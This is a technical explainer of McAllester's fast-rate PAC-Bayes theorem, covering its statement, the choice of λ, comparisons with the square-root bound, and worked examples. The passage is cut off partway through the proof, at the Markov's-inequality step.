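# McAllester's fast-rate PAC-Bayes theorem and how it bounds the loss of a randomised predictor

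## Randomised predictors and the problem of judging them by their training loss

PAC-Bayes theorems are results in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a program trained on some data performs on new data. Each theorem gives an upper limit on a learned predictor's average error on new data, and anyone with the training data can compute that limit. The predictors are randomised, meaning that they draw a rule from a probability distribution for each prediction. The computer scientist David McAllester proved the first theorems of this kind in the late 1990s. In *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, McAllester (2013) stated the fast-rate theorem, an inequality whose penalty for complexity is inversely proportional to the number of training examples.

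PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from Leslie Valiant's theory of learning. "Bayes" comes from the use of prior and posterior distributions, though these terms are used more loosely here than in Bayesian statistics.

### Why a chosen rule looks better than it is

A rule is any fixed procedure that turns an input into a prediction. It might be a threshold on air pressure that separates rainy days from dry ones, or a neural network with fixed weights. A loss function assigns each prediction a number between 0 and some maximum. In classification the usual loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. The examples below all use this loss.

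Suppose a learner has a sample of N examples, each an input with its right answer. The training loss L̂(h) of a rule h is its average loss on those N examples. The true loss L(h) is its expected loss on a new example from the probability distribution that produced the sample. The learner wants to know L(h) but can calculate only L̂(h), because the distribution is unknown.

To connect the two, the theory assumes that all N examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the theory and warns that users must judge case by case whether it holds. Weather on successive days violates it, though weather on well-separated days comes reasonably close to satisfying it.

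If a rule h is fixed before the sample is seen, its training loss is an average of N independent scores, each with expected value L(h), so it is an unbiased estimate of L(h). Catoni (2007) notes in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* that the expected training error no longer equals the true error when the learner uses the sample to pick the rule.

A simple case shows how misleading training loss can be. There are ten training examples, each consisting of 1,000 fair coin flips and a label, which is one more fair coin flip. There are also 1,000 rules. The first predicts that the label matches the first flip, the second that it matches the second flip, and so on. Every rule has a true loss of exactly 1/2. A given rule gets all ten labels right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 rules does so is about 62%. The chance that every rule makes two or more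 mistakes is about 1 in 50,000. A learner who picks the rule with the lowest training loss will therefore almost always report an error rate of 0 or 10%, although the rule's true error rate is 50%.

The standard repair is a bound that covers every rule at once, so that it also covers whichever one the learner picks. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, builds it in two steps. For a single rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (a classical limit on how far an average of bounded independent numbers strays from its mean) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

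L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ).

If each of M rules is allowed a failure probability of δ/M, then by the union bound the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, δ. The inequality then holds for all M rules together, with ln(M/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The extra ln M accounts for the learner's freedom to choose among the rules. In the coin example, with ten examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.70, so even the rule with a perfect record gets a limit worse than guessing, which is appropriate for so few examples. With 1,000 examples the square root falls to 0.07.

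The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" refers to the random draw of the sample. If a thousand laboratories each drew their own N examples and computed the bound with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most 50 of the bounds to fall below the true loss. Once a laboratory has its sample, its bound is either right or wrong, and the laboratory cannot tell which from the data.

### Weighing the rules in advance

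The learner can divide δ unequally among the rules, giving rule h the share δP(h), as long as the weights P(h) add up to 1 and are chosen before seeing the sample. The penalty for h is then √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2N ), which is smaller for rules with larger weights. The distribution P is called the prior, and bounds of this type are called Occam bounds because the learner can give large weights to rules with short descriptions.

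Langford calculates how much the error interval widens when the same sample is used both to choose a rule and to test it. A forecaster who always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those 100 days were not used to choose the rule, the square-root formula, applied on both sides with δ = 0.1, places the true error between 0.26 and 0.50. If they were also used to choose the rule, and the rule had a prior weight of 0.1, the interval widens to between 0.22 and 0.54.

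The Occam bound fails for rules with real-valued parameters, such as neural networks. A smooth prior gives each setting of the weights a probability of zero, so the bound contains ln(1/0), which is infinite. One solution is to round the weights to a fixed number of digits. The PAC-Bayes approach instead replaces the single rule with a probability distribution over rules.

### Randomised predictors and the KL divergence

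After seeing the sample, the learner chooses a distribution Q over rules, called the posterior. The randomised predictor, often called the Gibbs predictor or Gibbs classifier, draws a fresh rule from Q for each prediction. Its true loss L(Q) is the average of L(h) over rules drawn from Q, and its training loss L̂(Q) is the same average of L̂(h). If Q gives probability 3/4 to a rule with true loss 0.1 and 1/4 to a rule with true loss 0.3, then L(Q) is 0.15.

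Few people would deploy such a predictor for its own sake. In Catoni's account, the randomness is there to smooth the dependence of the chosen rule on the sample. A learner who prefers one rule can centre a narrow Q on it, and the random draws will then agree with that rule on nearly all inputs. Alternatively, the rules can vote with weights Q. In a two-class problem, the vote is wrong only where rules carrying at least half the weight are wrong, so its error rate is at most 2L(Q), twice that of the random draw. One would expect the vote to do better than the random draw, but McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, left guaranteeing this as an open problem.

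The term ln 1/P(h) now needs a replacement that makes sense for distributions. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short:

KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

For continuous distributions Q(h) and P(h) are densities. With four rules and an even prior the sum is short enough to do by hand:

| Rule | Prior P | Posterior Q | ln(Q/P) | Q × ln(Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
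| A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/8 | −0.693 | −0.087 |
| D | 1/4 | 1/8 | −0.693 | −0.087 |

The last column adds up to 0.173, so the divergence of this posterior from the prior is 0.173 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If Q put all its weight on rule A, the divergence would be ln 1/P(A), which is ln 4, or about 1.386. The Occam penalty is therefore the special case in which the posterior is concentrated on a single rule. The divergence is zero only when Q equals P, and it is infinite when Q gives weight to a rule that has zero probability under P. It is also asymmetric. For a posterior split evenly between A and B, KL(Q‖P) is ln 2, but KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

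Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, interprets the KL divergence KL(Q‖P) as the information gained in specialising from P to Q, which normally comes from the sample. On that interpretation, the penalty measures how much the learner relied on the data to choose Q. For the 1,000 coin-flip rules and a uniform prior, the penalty is ln 1,000 (about 6.9 nats) if Q picks a single rule and ln 2 (about 0.7 nats) if Q is spread evenly over half of them.

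### A prior that nobody has to believe

A Bayesian statistician starts from a joint distribution over rules and data and conditions on the data. Bayes' rule then determines the posterior, and the conclusions are only as good as the joint distribution. PAC-Bayes theory has no joint distribution. Examples are drawn from one distribution, the learner has a distribution P over rules, and McAllester assumes no relationship between the two. The bound therefore holds even when the prior is poor, although it is then large. Langford prints "prior" in quotation marks for this reason.

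The posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. Langford, Seeger and Megiddo point out in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers* that it may depend on the sample in any way, so the guarantee covers a posterior from a poor optimiser as well as one from an exact calculation. However, the learner must fix the prior P before looking at the sample.

McAllester (1999) originally developed the theory, in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, to combine priors that encode what an expert expects of a problem with guarantees that hold for every distribution of independent examples. The 2003 paper adds a practical reason for this combination, citing experiments by Michael Kearns and colleagues in which Bayesian methods tended to overfit when the Bayesian assumptions failed.

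### The square-root bound, slow rates and fast rates

For losses between 0 and 1, the main theorem of McAllester's 2003 paper runs as follows. Fix any prior P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln N + 2) / (2N − 1) ).

The bound holds for all posteriors at the same time, so it holds for the one the learner ends up with. With 1,000 rules, an even prior, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, a posterior on a single rule incurs a penalty of 0.097, and one spread over half the rules incurs a penalty of 0.079. The second penalty would be lower without the term ln N + 2, which does not depend on Q. Later work reduced this term. In the version that Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, give as the modern form, the term is at most ln(2 + √(2N)) and the denominator is 2N, which lowers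 the second penalty to 0.061.

If the divergence is held fixed, the penalty in this bound shrinks roughly as 1/√N, which is the slow rate. Reducing the penalty tenfold then requires a sample 100 times larger. At the fast rate, the penalty shrinks as 1/N, so a sample ten times larger is enough. For example, if the divergence and ln(1/δ) add up to 10, increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the slow penalty √(10/(2N)) from 0.071 to 0.0071 and the fast penalty 10/N from 0.010 to 0.0001.

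A fast rate is possible because error counts vary far less when errors are rare. Suppose a single fixed rule makes no mistakes on 100 fresh examples. If its true error were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^100, which is below 5% for any p above 0.03. The square-root formula would give a looser limit of 0.12, because it allows for as much variation as a coin toss produces. Fast rates therefore help when the training loss is near zero. The fast-rate theorem multiplies that loss by a constant larger than 1, which adds almost nothing to the bound when the loss is near zero and a good deal when it is not.

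Both rates describe the penalty at a fixed divergence, but Q usually moves further from P as the data grow. Maurer considers it normal in machine learning for KL(Q‖P) to grow faster than the logarithm of N, so a real learning curve can fall more slowly than the name "fast-rate" suggests.

### Who proved what

In 1997 John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator, which Alquier places at the start of the literature. A year later McAllester (1998) proved the first PAC-Bayes theorems proper in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*. One was the Occam-type bound for countable sets of rules, and the other was a bound for one special kind of posterior, the prior restricted to a subset of rules and rescaled. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the second result to arbitrary posteriors. The proof first bounded an average of square roots and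 then passed to the square root of the divergence. Robert Schapire found a direct proof, and the 2003 paper credits Schapire with simplifying and strengthening the theorem.

John Langford and Matthias Seeger tightened the inequality. Their binary KL bound, from 2001 and 2002, treats the training loss and the true loss as the biases of two coins and limits the KL divergence between them. The square-root bound follows from it by a cruder estimate. Maurer's note, which first circulated in 2004, roughly halved the logarithmic term in the binary KL bound.

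Olivier Catoni, a French mathematician, came to the subject from statistics and borrowed tools from statistical mechanics. In his 2007 monograph, he calls McAllester the pioneer of the approach and develops a different family of bounds, with a free parameter that the user sets in advance. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues count Catoni's bound and the binary KL bound among the tightest for bounded losses. Alquier, a former doctoral student of Catoni's, describes the monograph as quite technical for a beginner and thinks the field still overlooks many of its techniques.

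The 2013 tutorial made part of that work easy to use, and the fast-rate theorem carries McAllester's name because of the simple form it takes there. McAllester credits Catoni for the substance. He describes the theorem as a corollary of Catoni's statements, adapts the proof from the monograph, and lists a bound for dropout (a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network) as the tutorial's only original contribution. The factor in front of the training loss also has a precedent in the monograph, where Catoni remarks that a more complicated coefficient is at most 1/(1 − λ/2N). Catoni's λ is N divided by McAllester's, so in McAllester's notation this becomes the tutorial's factor, 1/(1 − 1/(2λ)).

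## The statement of the theorem, term by term

McAllester states the fast-rate theorem for any loss that lies between 0 and a maximum L_max. The learner first chooses a prior P and a number λ larger than 1/2, and only then draws a sample of N independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over that draw, every posterior Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ [ L̂(Q) + (λ L_max / N) · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) ] / (1 − 1/(2λ)).

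The formula is easier to read with an abbreviation for the complexity term:

c = L_max · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

The theorem then becomes L(Q) ≤ (L̂(Q) + λc) / (1 − 1/(2λ)). The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the training loss and the complexity term, with weights that depend only on λ. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) calls the result McAllester's "Linear PAC-Bayes bound".

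Suppose a randomised classifier gets 3% of N = 10,000 training examples wrong, its posterior has a divergence of 97 nats from the prior, and δ is 0.05. The maximum loss is 1 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so c is about (97 + 3)/10,000 = 0.01. At λ = 2 the bound is (0.03 + 0.02)/0.75, or about 0.067. The true error rate can exceed 6.7% only if the training sample is among the 5% of samples for which the bound can fail.

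Raising the confidence level loosens the bound only slightly, because δ enters only through its logarithm. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds 10.8 to the 100 in the numerator of c, which raises the bound from 0.067 to 0.070.

### Bounded losses and independent examples

The loss needs a maximum because a very rare example with an enormous loss could dominate the true loss without appearing in the sample. Error rates have a maximum automatically, but squared error and log loss can grow without limit. For such losses, McAllester picks an "outlier threshold" L_max and replaces the loss with the smaller of the loss and L_max, so the guarantee covers only the clipped loss.

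Rescaling any bounded loss to run from 0 to 1 would give the same result. McAllester keeps L_max in the formula because this threshold is a design decision. The complexity term is proportional to L_max, so a higher threshold makes the bound larger, but a lower one ignores more of the loss from large errors.

In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) clip the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a classifier gives the right answer. They raise every probability below a floor p_min to p_min, so the loss cannot exceed ln(1/p_min). With a floor of one in 100,000, L_max would be about 11.5, and c would be 11.5 times what it is for the error rate of the same posterior. A bound on the unclipped loss would also need a limit on the average excess above L_max, which requires an assumption about how often large losses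 occur. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trace this two-part approach to work by Alquier in 2006.

The sample must consist of independent draws from the distribution on which the predictor will be judged. Suppose the 10,000 examples above were really 5,000 images, each stored twice. The training loss would not change, but the correct N would be 5,000, so c would be 0.02 and the bound at λ = 2 would be 0.093 instead of 0.067. A learner who used N = 10,000 could not detect the mistake from the formula.

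### Choices before the sample and choices after it

The prior must not depend on the examples that enter the bound. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, and a learner who has seen 1,000 examples builds a lookup table that reproduces every label, then chooses a prior with all its weight on that table. The training loss and the divergence are both zero, and at λ = 1 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives 0.006, although the table is wrong on half of all new inputs. The restriction covers only the examples in the bound. Banerjee and Montúfar point out that the prior may depend on the distribution that generates the data, if the learner knows something about it.

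The learner must also fix λ before seeing the sample. For each λ, the set of samples on which the inequality fails for at least one Q has probability at most δ. This set can change with λ, so the probability that the sample falls in the set for at least one λ can exceed δ. A learner who picks the most favourable λ after seeing the sample needs the inequalities for all λ to hold at once, which the theorem does not guarantee.

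Banerjee and Montúfar identify this mistake in two bounds published by specialists for related theorems. Both bounds optimise a parameter of the same kind as λ without including a term to account for the choice. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues add that Hellström and Durisi, who published one of the two, later repaired their result with a different argument. McAllester avoids the mistake by fixing a short list of values for λ beforehand and choosing among them, which adds a small logarithmic term to the bound.

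The posterior Q, by contrast, can be any distribution. Because the inequality holds for all Q at once, the learner can train a hundred networks, compute the bound for each with the same prior and the same λ, and keep the network with the lowest value without correcting for the selection. Choosing the network by its score on a test set would require such a correction. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues add that, since Q need not come from Bayes' rule, it makes no sense to ask whether it approximates a "true" posterior.

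The theorem bounds only the average loss over draws from Q, so a learner who draws one rule and keeps it may get a rule whose loss exceeds the bound. Alquier proves a bound for that case. It replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of log(Q/P) over draws from Q, with the value of log(Q/P) at the drawn rule. The probability in this bound is over the draws of both the sample and the rule.

### In what sense the bound is fast

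The bound multiplies the training loss by 1/(1 − 1/(2λ)) and the complexity term by λ/(1 − 1/(2λ)). For the running example, with training loss 0.03 and c = 0.01, this gives the following bounds.

| λ | Factor on training loss | Factor on c | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.00 | 3.60 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.080 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 0.0675 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.0667 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 3.60 | 0.072 |
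| 10 | 1.05 | 10.53 | 0.137 |

The theorem requires λ > 1/2 because the denominator is zero at λ = 1/2. Values between 1/2 and 1 are valid but useless, because both factors are larger than at λ = 1. As λ increases above 1, the factor on the training loss falls towards 1, but the factor on c grows roughly linearly with λ.

The bound is fast in the sense that, for a fixed λ and a fixed divergence, the part that comes from c shrinks as 1/N. But the factor on the training loss stays above 1 however large the sample is, so the bound approaches a multiple of the training loss at this rate. With a training loss of 0.03, the bound can never fall below 0.06 at λ = 1 or below 0.04 at λ = 2.

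Catoni's closely related bound also multiplies the training loss by a factor that always exceeds 1. Yang, Sun and Roy (2019) note this in *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes*, and add that the constants on the complexity term get worse as the factor approaches 1. They recover a bound of this type by a different method, which gives a fast rate only if the factor is above 1. In their view, a well-trained predictor usually has a training loss close to zero, where the extra factor matters little.

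### The best λ and the value there

The λ that minimises the bound follows from elementary calculus. Write the bound as

B(λ) = (2λL̂ + 2λ²c) / (2λ − 1).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2cλ² − 2cλ − L̂ = 0, and the root above 1/2 is

λ* = (1 + √(1 + 2L̂/c)) / 2.

The best λ thus depends only on the ratio of the training loss to the complexity term. It is 1 when the training loss is zero, and it grows as errors on the sample come to outweigh complexity. Substituting λ* into B(λ) gives

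B(λ*) = L̂ + c + √(c² + 2cL̂).

In the running example L̂/c is 3, so λ* = (1 + √7)/2 ≈ 1.82 and the bound is 0.04 + √0.0007 ≈ 0.0665. The values 1.5 and 2 in the table give bounds almost as small, so a rough advance guess of L̂/c is enough to choose a λ with a nearly optimal bound.

Since λ* depends on the sample through L̂ and c, the theorem as stated does not license the closed form as a bound. It is the value that the learner would have obtained by guessing λ* beforehand. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues do prove a bound of this shape, by a route without λ. They weaken the binary KL bound to

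L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √(2c·L(Q)),

and solve this as a quadratic inequality in √L(Q). Their answer is (√(L̂ + c/2) + √(c/2))², which expands to the closed form above. The price is an extra ln(2√N) in the numerator of c. In the running example that adds 5.3 to 100, and the bound rises from 0.0665 to 0.0678.

When the training loss is zero, the closed form reduces to 2c. For a single fixed rule that makes no mistakes on 100 examples, with δ = 0.05, 2c = 2 × 3/100 = 0.06, which is twice the exact limit of 0.03. The factor of 2 comes from the simple form of the theorem, and sharper versions remove it.

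When the training loss is positive and N is large, the square root in the closed form is approximately √(2cL̂), which shrinks only as 1/√N. With the best λ for each sample size, the bound therefore approaches the training loss, but at the slow rate. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call bounds of this shape "mixed-rate". According to Alquier, bounds computed from the sample generally shrink as 1/√N, but as 1/N when the training loss is zero.

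### When the square-root bound is smaller

For losses between 0 and 1, the square-root bound in the same notation is L̂ + √(c/2). This omits a small logarithmic term so that both bounds use the same c. In the running example, the square-root bound is 0.03 + √0.005 ≈ 0.101, while the fast-rate bound at its best λ is 0.0665.

The next table keeps the training loss at 0.03 and the sum of the divergence and ln(1/δ) at 100, and varies the sample size.

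| N | c | Square-root bound | Fast-rate, λ = 1.82 | Fast-rate, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.254 | 0.292 | 0.256 (λ = 1.13) |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.0665 | 0.0665 (λ = 1.82) |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0524 | 0.0439 | 0.0388 (λ = 4.41) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0371 | 0.0416 | 0.0326 (λ = 12.8) |

With a million examples, the fast-rate bound at λ = 1.82 is looser than the slow-rate bound, because it cannot fall below 1.38 times the training loss. With the best λ, the fast-rate bound is tighter in every row except the first, where it is slightly looser.

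For equal c, the fast-rate form at its best λ is smaller than the square-root bound exactly when the square-root bound is below 1/4. The closed form is the value of x at which the curve y = L̂ + √(2cx) meets the diagonal y = x. The curve lies above the diagonal to the left of that point and below it to the right. At x = 1/4 the height of the curve is L̂ + √(c/2), which is the square-root bound. If this height is below 1/4, the curve meets the diagonal to the left of x = 1/4, and because the curve rises with x, the closed form is smaller than the square-root bound. If the height is above 1/4, the same argument shows that the closed form is larger.

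If the square-root bound is below 1/4, the curve is under the diagonal at x = 1/4, so the meeting point lies further left. Because the curve is rising, its height at the meeting point is less than its height at 1/4, so the fast-rate value is the smaller of the two bounds. If the square-root bound is above 1/4, the meeting point lies further right and the fast-rate value is the larger. If either bound equals 1/4, so does the other.

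When the training loss L̂ is below 1/4, the fast-rate bound is smaller than the square-root bound only if the complexity c is less than 2(1/4 − L̂)². This limit is 0.125 for a training loss of zero, 0.097 for 0.03, 0.045 for 0.1 and 0.005 for 0.2. When the training loss is 1/4 or more, the square-root bound is smaller for every positive c.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues give the condition as L(Q) < 1/4, in terms of the true loss. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) repeats it with the words "when and only when". The condition correctly compares the two inequalities before they are solved for L(Q), but it does not determine which computed bound is smaller. With a training loss of 0.1 and c = 0.1, the square-root bound is 0.324 and the fast-rate bound is 0.373, even if the true loss is 0.12, which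 satisfies the condition. A learner can apply the rule for the computed bound without knowing the true loss.

García-Pérez and colleagues also mapped which of several explicit bounds is smallest for each combination of training loss and complexity. The square-root bound was smallest over the largest area of the map, while a slightly sharper variant of the closed form was smallest where training loss and complexity were both small. The choice of formula still affects results in current applications. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several of these bounds on language models used as judges in safety oversight, and finds that a generalised version of Catoni's bound is the tightest.

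## How the theorem is proved

McAllester first proves the Occam bound, a simpler result for single rules, because its proof is short and easy to picture. That proof shows where the fast rate and the factor 1/(1 − 1/(2λ)) come from. The proof for randomised predictors is similar in outline, but McAllester compares the posterior with the prior instead of adding up the failure probabilities of individual rules.

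All losses in this section lie between 0 and 1. For a loss with maximum L_max, one divides every loss by L_max, applies the theorem and multiplies the resulting bound by L_max.

### Why small losses vary little

Let X be the loss of one fixed rule on a random example, and let L be its mean. Because X lies between 0 and 1, X² is never larger than X, so the average of X² is at most L. The variance is the average of X² minus L², and therefore

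Var(X) ≤ L − L² = L(1 − L).

The variance of X is at most L(1 − L), with equality when the loss takes only the values 0 and 1. The training loss is an average of N independent copies of X, so its variance is at most L(1 − L)/N. With N = 10,000, its standard deviation is at most 0.005 for a rule with true loss 1/2 and at most about 0.0017 for a rule with true loss 0.03.

The relative Chernoff inequality turns this fact into a probability. For a fixed rule h and any ε > 0,

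Pr( L̂(h) ≤ L(h) − ε ) ≤ exp( −Nε² / (2L(h)) ).

*Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) states the inequality above for any independent random variables between 0 and 1. It also gives a matching inequality for training losses that are too high, with a 3 in place of the 2. The learner needs only the first inequality, because the problem is a training loss that greatly underestimates the true loss.

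Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of the same event to exp(−2Nε²), whatever the value of L(h). The Chernoff limit is smaller whenever L(h) is below 1/4, the same threshold as in the comparison between the square-root and fast-rate bounds. For a rule with true loss 0.03 and N = 10,000, the Chernoff limit on the chance of a training loss of 0.025 or less is 0.016, compared with 0.61 from Hoeffding's inequality.

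The proof of the Chernoff inequality uses a method that returns in the randomised case. It takes an exponential and then applies Markov's inequality: a non-negative random quantity with mean m reaches a value t with probability at most m/t. For any η > 0 and x ≥ 0,

e^(−ηx) ≤ 1 − ηx + η²x²/2.

Put X in place of x and average. Since the average of X² is at most L, the average of e^(−ηX) is at most 1 − ηL + η²L/2, which is at most exp(−ηL + η²L/2). The examples are independent, so the average of exp(−ηN·L̂) is at most the N-th power of this. Markov's inequality then gives

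Pr( L̂ ≤ L − ε ) ≤ exp( N(η²L/2 − ηε) ),

and the choice η = ε/L gives the result.

The inequality uses L where the variance would be more accurate. If the loss is always 0 or 1, its variance is L(1 − L), which is close to L when errors are rare. The difference can be large if the loss can also take values between 0 and 1. For example, a loss that always equals 0.3 has zero variance. This difference is the reason for developing bounds that use the measured variance.

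### The Occam bound

Let the set of rules be countable, with a prior weight P(h) for each rule, and write

c(h) = ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / N.

The Occam bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for every rule h and every λ > 1/2 together:

L(h) ≤ ( L̂(h) + λc(h) ) / (1 − 1/(2λ)).

To prove it, give each rule its own margin, ε(h) = √(2L(h)c(h)). The learner cannot calculate this margin, because L(h) is unknown, but it is a fixed number and the proof needs nothing more. With this margin the Chernoff limit becomes e^(−N·c(h)), which equals δP(h). The prior weights add up to 1, so by the union bound the chance that any rule exceeds its margin is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule therefore satisfies

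L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( 2c(h)·L(h) ).

The true loss now appears on both sides. McAllester removes it from the square root with the identity

√(ab) = inf over λ > 0 of ( a/(2λ) + λb/2 ).

The sum on the right is never smaller than √(ab), because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, and the two are equal at λ = √(a/b). With a = L(h) and b = 2c(h), this gives

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + L(h)/(2λ) + λc(h).

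Moving L(h)/(2λ) to the left gives (1 − 1/(2λ))·L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + λc(h). Dividing by 1 − 1/(2λ), which requires λ > 1/2, completes the proof. The training loss is multiplied by 1/(1 − 1/(2λ)) in the final bound because the unknown true loss had to be removed from the right-hand side.

The inequality with the square root does not contain λ, so once it holds, the bound holds for every λ simultaneously, and the learner can choose λ after seeing the sample. The closed form L̂ + c + √(c² + 2cL̂) is therefore a valid bound for single rules from a countable set, although the theorem for randomised predictors does not justify it.

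### Rules with finite precision

McAllester applies the Occam bound to rules with d parameters of b bits each. There are 2^(bd) such rules. Under a uniform prior, the penalty ln(1/P(h)) is bd·ln 2 for each rule, which is the rule's length in bits converted to nats.

A rule with 100 parameters of 8 bits each takes up 800 bits, or about 555 nats. If N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and the training loss is 0.03, then c is 0.056 and the bound at its best λ is 0.166. With 100,000 examples, the bound falls to 0.055. With 10,000 examples but 32 bits per parameter, it rises to 0.50, even if the extra bits change almost none of the rule's predictions.

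A prior that favours sparse rules reduces the penalty when most parameters are zero. McAllester's version draws the number s of non-zero parameters uniformly from 1 to d, then draws s positions and s values uniformly. The penalty becomes ln d + s(ln d + b·ln 2). With 10,000 parameters of 8 bits each, 100 of them non-zero, the penalty is about 1,485 nats, compared with about 55,452 for the uniform prior.

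The 32-bit example shows a weakness of the union bound, which adds the failure probabilities of different rules as if no two rules failed on the same sample. Two networks that differ in the last digit of one weight fail on almost the same samples, but the union bound still adds both failure probabilities in full. In *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, van Erven (2014) calls the union bound crude for rules with very similar losses and presents PAC-Bayes bounds as a continuous version of it.

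### The function behind the randomised proof

The full proof, in the tutorial's appendix, uses two ways to compare a training loss q with a true loss p. One is the binary KL divergence, the KL divergence between two coin flips with biases q and p:

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

The tutorial prints the last fraction upside down. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the printed version gives −0.175, but a divergence cannot be negative. The correct version gives 0.037.

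The other is a simpler function with a parameter γ:

D_γ(q, p) = γq − ln(1 − p + p·e^γ).

For fixed γ and p, this is a straight line in q that lies on or below the curve kl(q, p) and touches it at one point. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives

e^γ = q(1 − p) / ( p(1 − q) ).

With this γ, the expression 1 − p + p·e^γ equals (1 − p)/(1 − q), and D_γ(q, p) becomes kl(q, p). The binary KL divergence is therefore the largest value of D_γ over all γ. The maximising γ is negative when q is below p, and the theorem uses γ = −1/λ. Because this value is negative, D_γ(q, p) increases with the true loss and decreases with the training loss, so an upper bound on D_γ also gives an upper bound on the true loss.

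For losses of 0 and 1, the relative Chernoff inequality follows from a stronger inequality with exponent −N·kl(L − ε, L). *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (Mulzer, 2018) proves the stronger inequality by choosing the best parameter in an exponential average. *PAC-Bayes Analysis* (Dekel and Dvijotham, 2011) shows that kl(a, b) is at least (b − a)²/(2b) when a is below b, and substituting this lower bound into Mulzer's exponent gives the relative Chernoff exponent. In the earlier example, Mulzer's inequality lowers the limit on the probability from 0.016 to 0.011.

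Many PAC-Bayes proofs follow the same steps with other functions in place of D_γ. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) gives a general version for any convex function of the two losses. Below, E_S is the average over random samples, and E_P and E_Q are the averages over rules drawn from P and Q.

### Step 1: the exponential moment is at most 1

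For any fixed rule h and any fixed γ,

E_S[ exp( N·D_γ(L̂(h), L(h)) ) ] ≤ 1.

The exponential function is convex, so between x = 0 and x = 1 its graph lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

e^(γx) ≤ 1 − x + x·e^γ.

Averaging over the loss X shows that the mean of e^(γX) is at most 1 − L + L·e^γ. Because the examples are independent, the mean of e^(γN·L̂) is the N-th power of the mean of e^(γX), so it is at most (1 − L + L·e^γ)^N. Dividing by (1 − L + L·e^γ)^N gives the claim.

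One can check this by hand with a single example and a rule whose true loss is 1/2. At γ = −1, the exponential is 1.462 if the rule is right and 0.538 if it is wrong, each with probability 1/2, so the average is exactly 1.

This step requires the examples to be independent and the loss to be bounded. Catoni allows the examples to come from different distributions and defines the true loss as the average over those distributions. The step is exact for error rates, because the straight line and the exponential agree at 0 and 1. For other losses, it treats the loss as a coin flip with the same mean, which has the largest variance that the mean allows. Catoni used a variance-based Bernstein bound here in earlier versions of his work, but found that the exact formula for a coin flip gives simpler and tighter results.

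The binary KL divergence does not satisfy the same inequality. Maurer shows that, for losses of 0 and 1, its exponential moment lies between √N and 2√N, or between 100 and 200 for N = 10,000. This moment produces the logarithmic term in the binary KL bound. Using D_γ avoids this term, but the resulting bound holds only for a γ chosen in advance.

### Step 2: average over the prior

The inequality in Step 1 holds for each rule, so it also holds on average over rules drawn from P. Everything inside the averages is positive, which allows the two averages to change places:

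E_S[ Z ] ≤ 1, where Z = E_P[ exp( N·D_γ(L̂(h), L(h)) ) ].

Z is a single number for each sample. It is large when the prior gives much weight to rules whose training losses are far below their true losses. The learner cannot compute Z because it depends on the true losses.

The exchange requires a prior P that does not depend on the sample. If P changed with the sample, there would be no fixed distribution over which to average Step 1, which is why the proof fails for the lookup table in the previous section. When P is independent of the sample, the exchange is an equality, so it does not loosen the bound.

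### Step 3: Markov's inequality

Since Z is positive and its mean is at most 1, Markov's inequality gives

Pr( Z > 1/δ ) ≤ δ.

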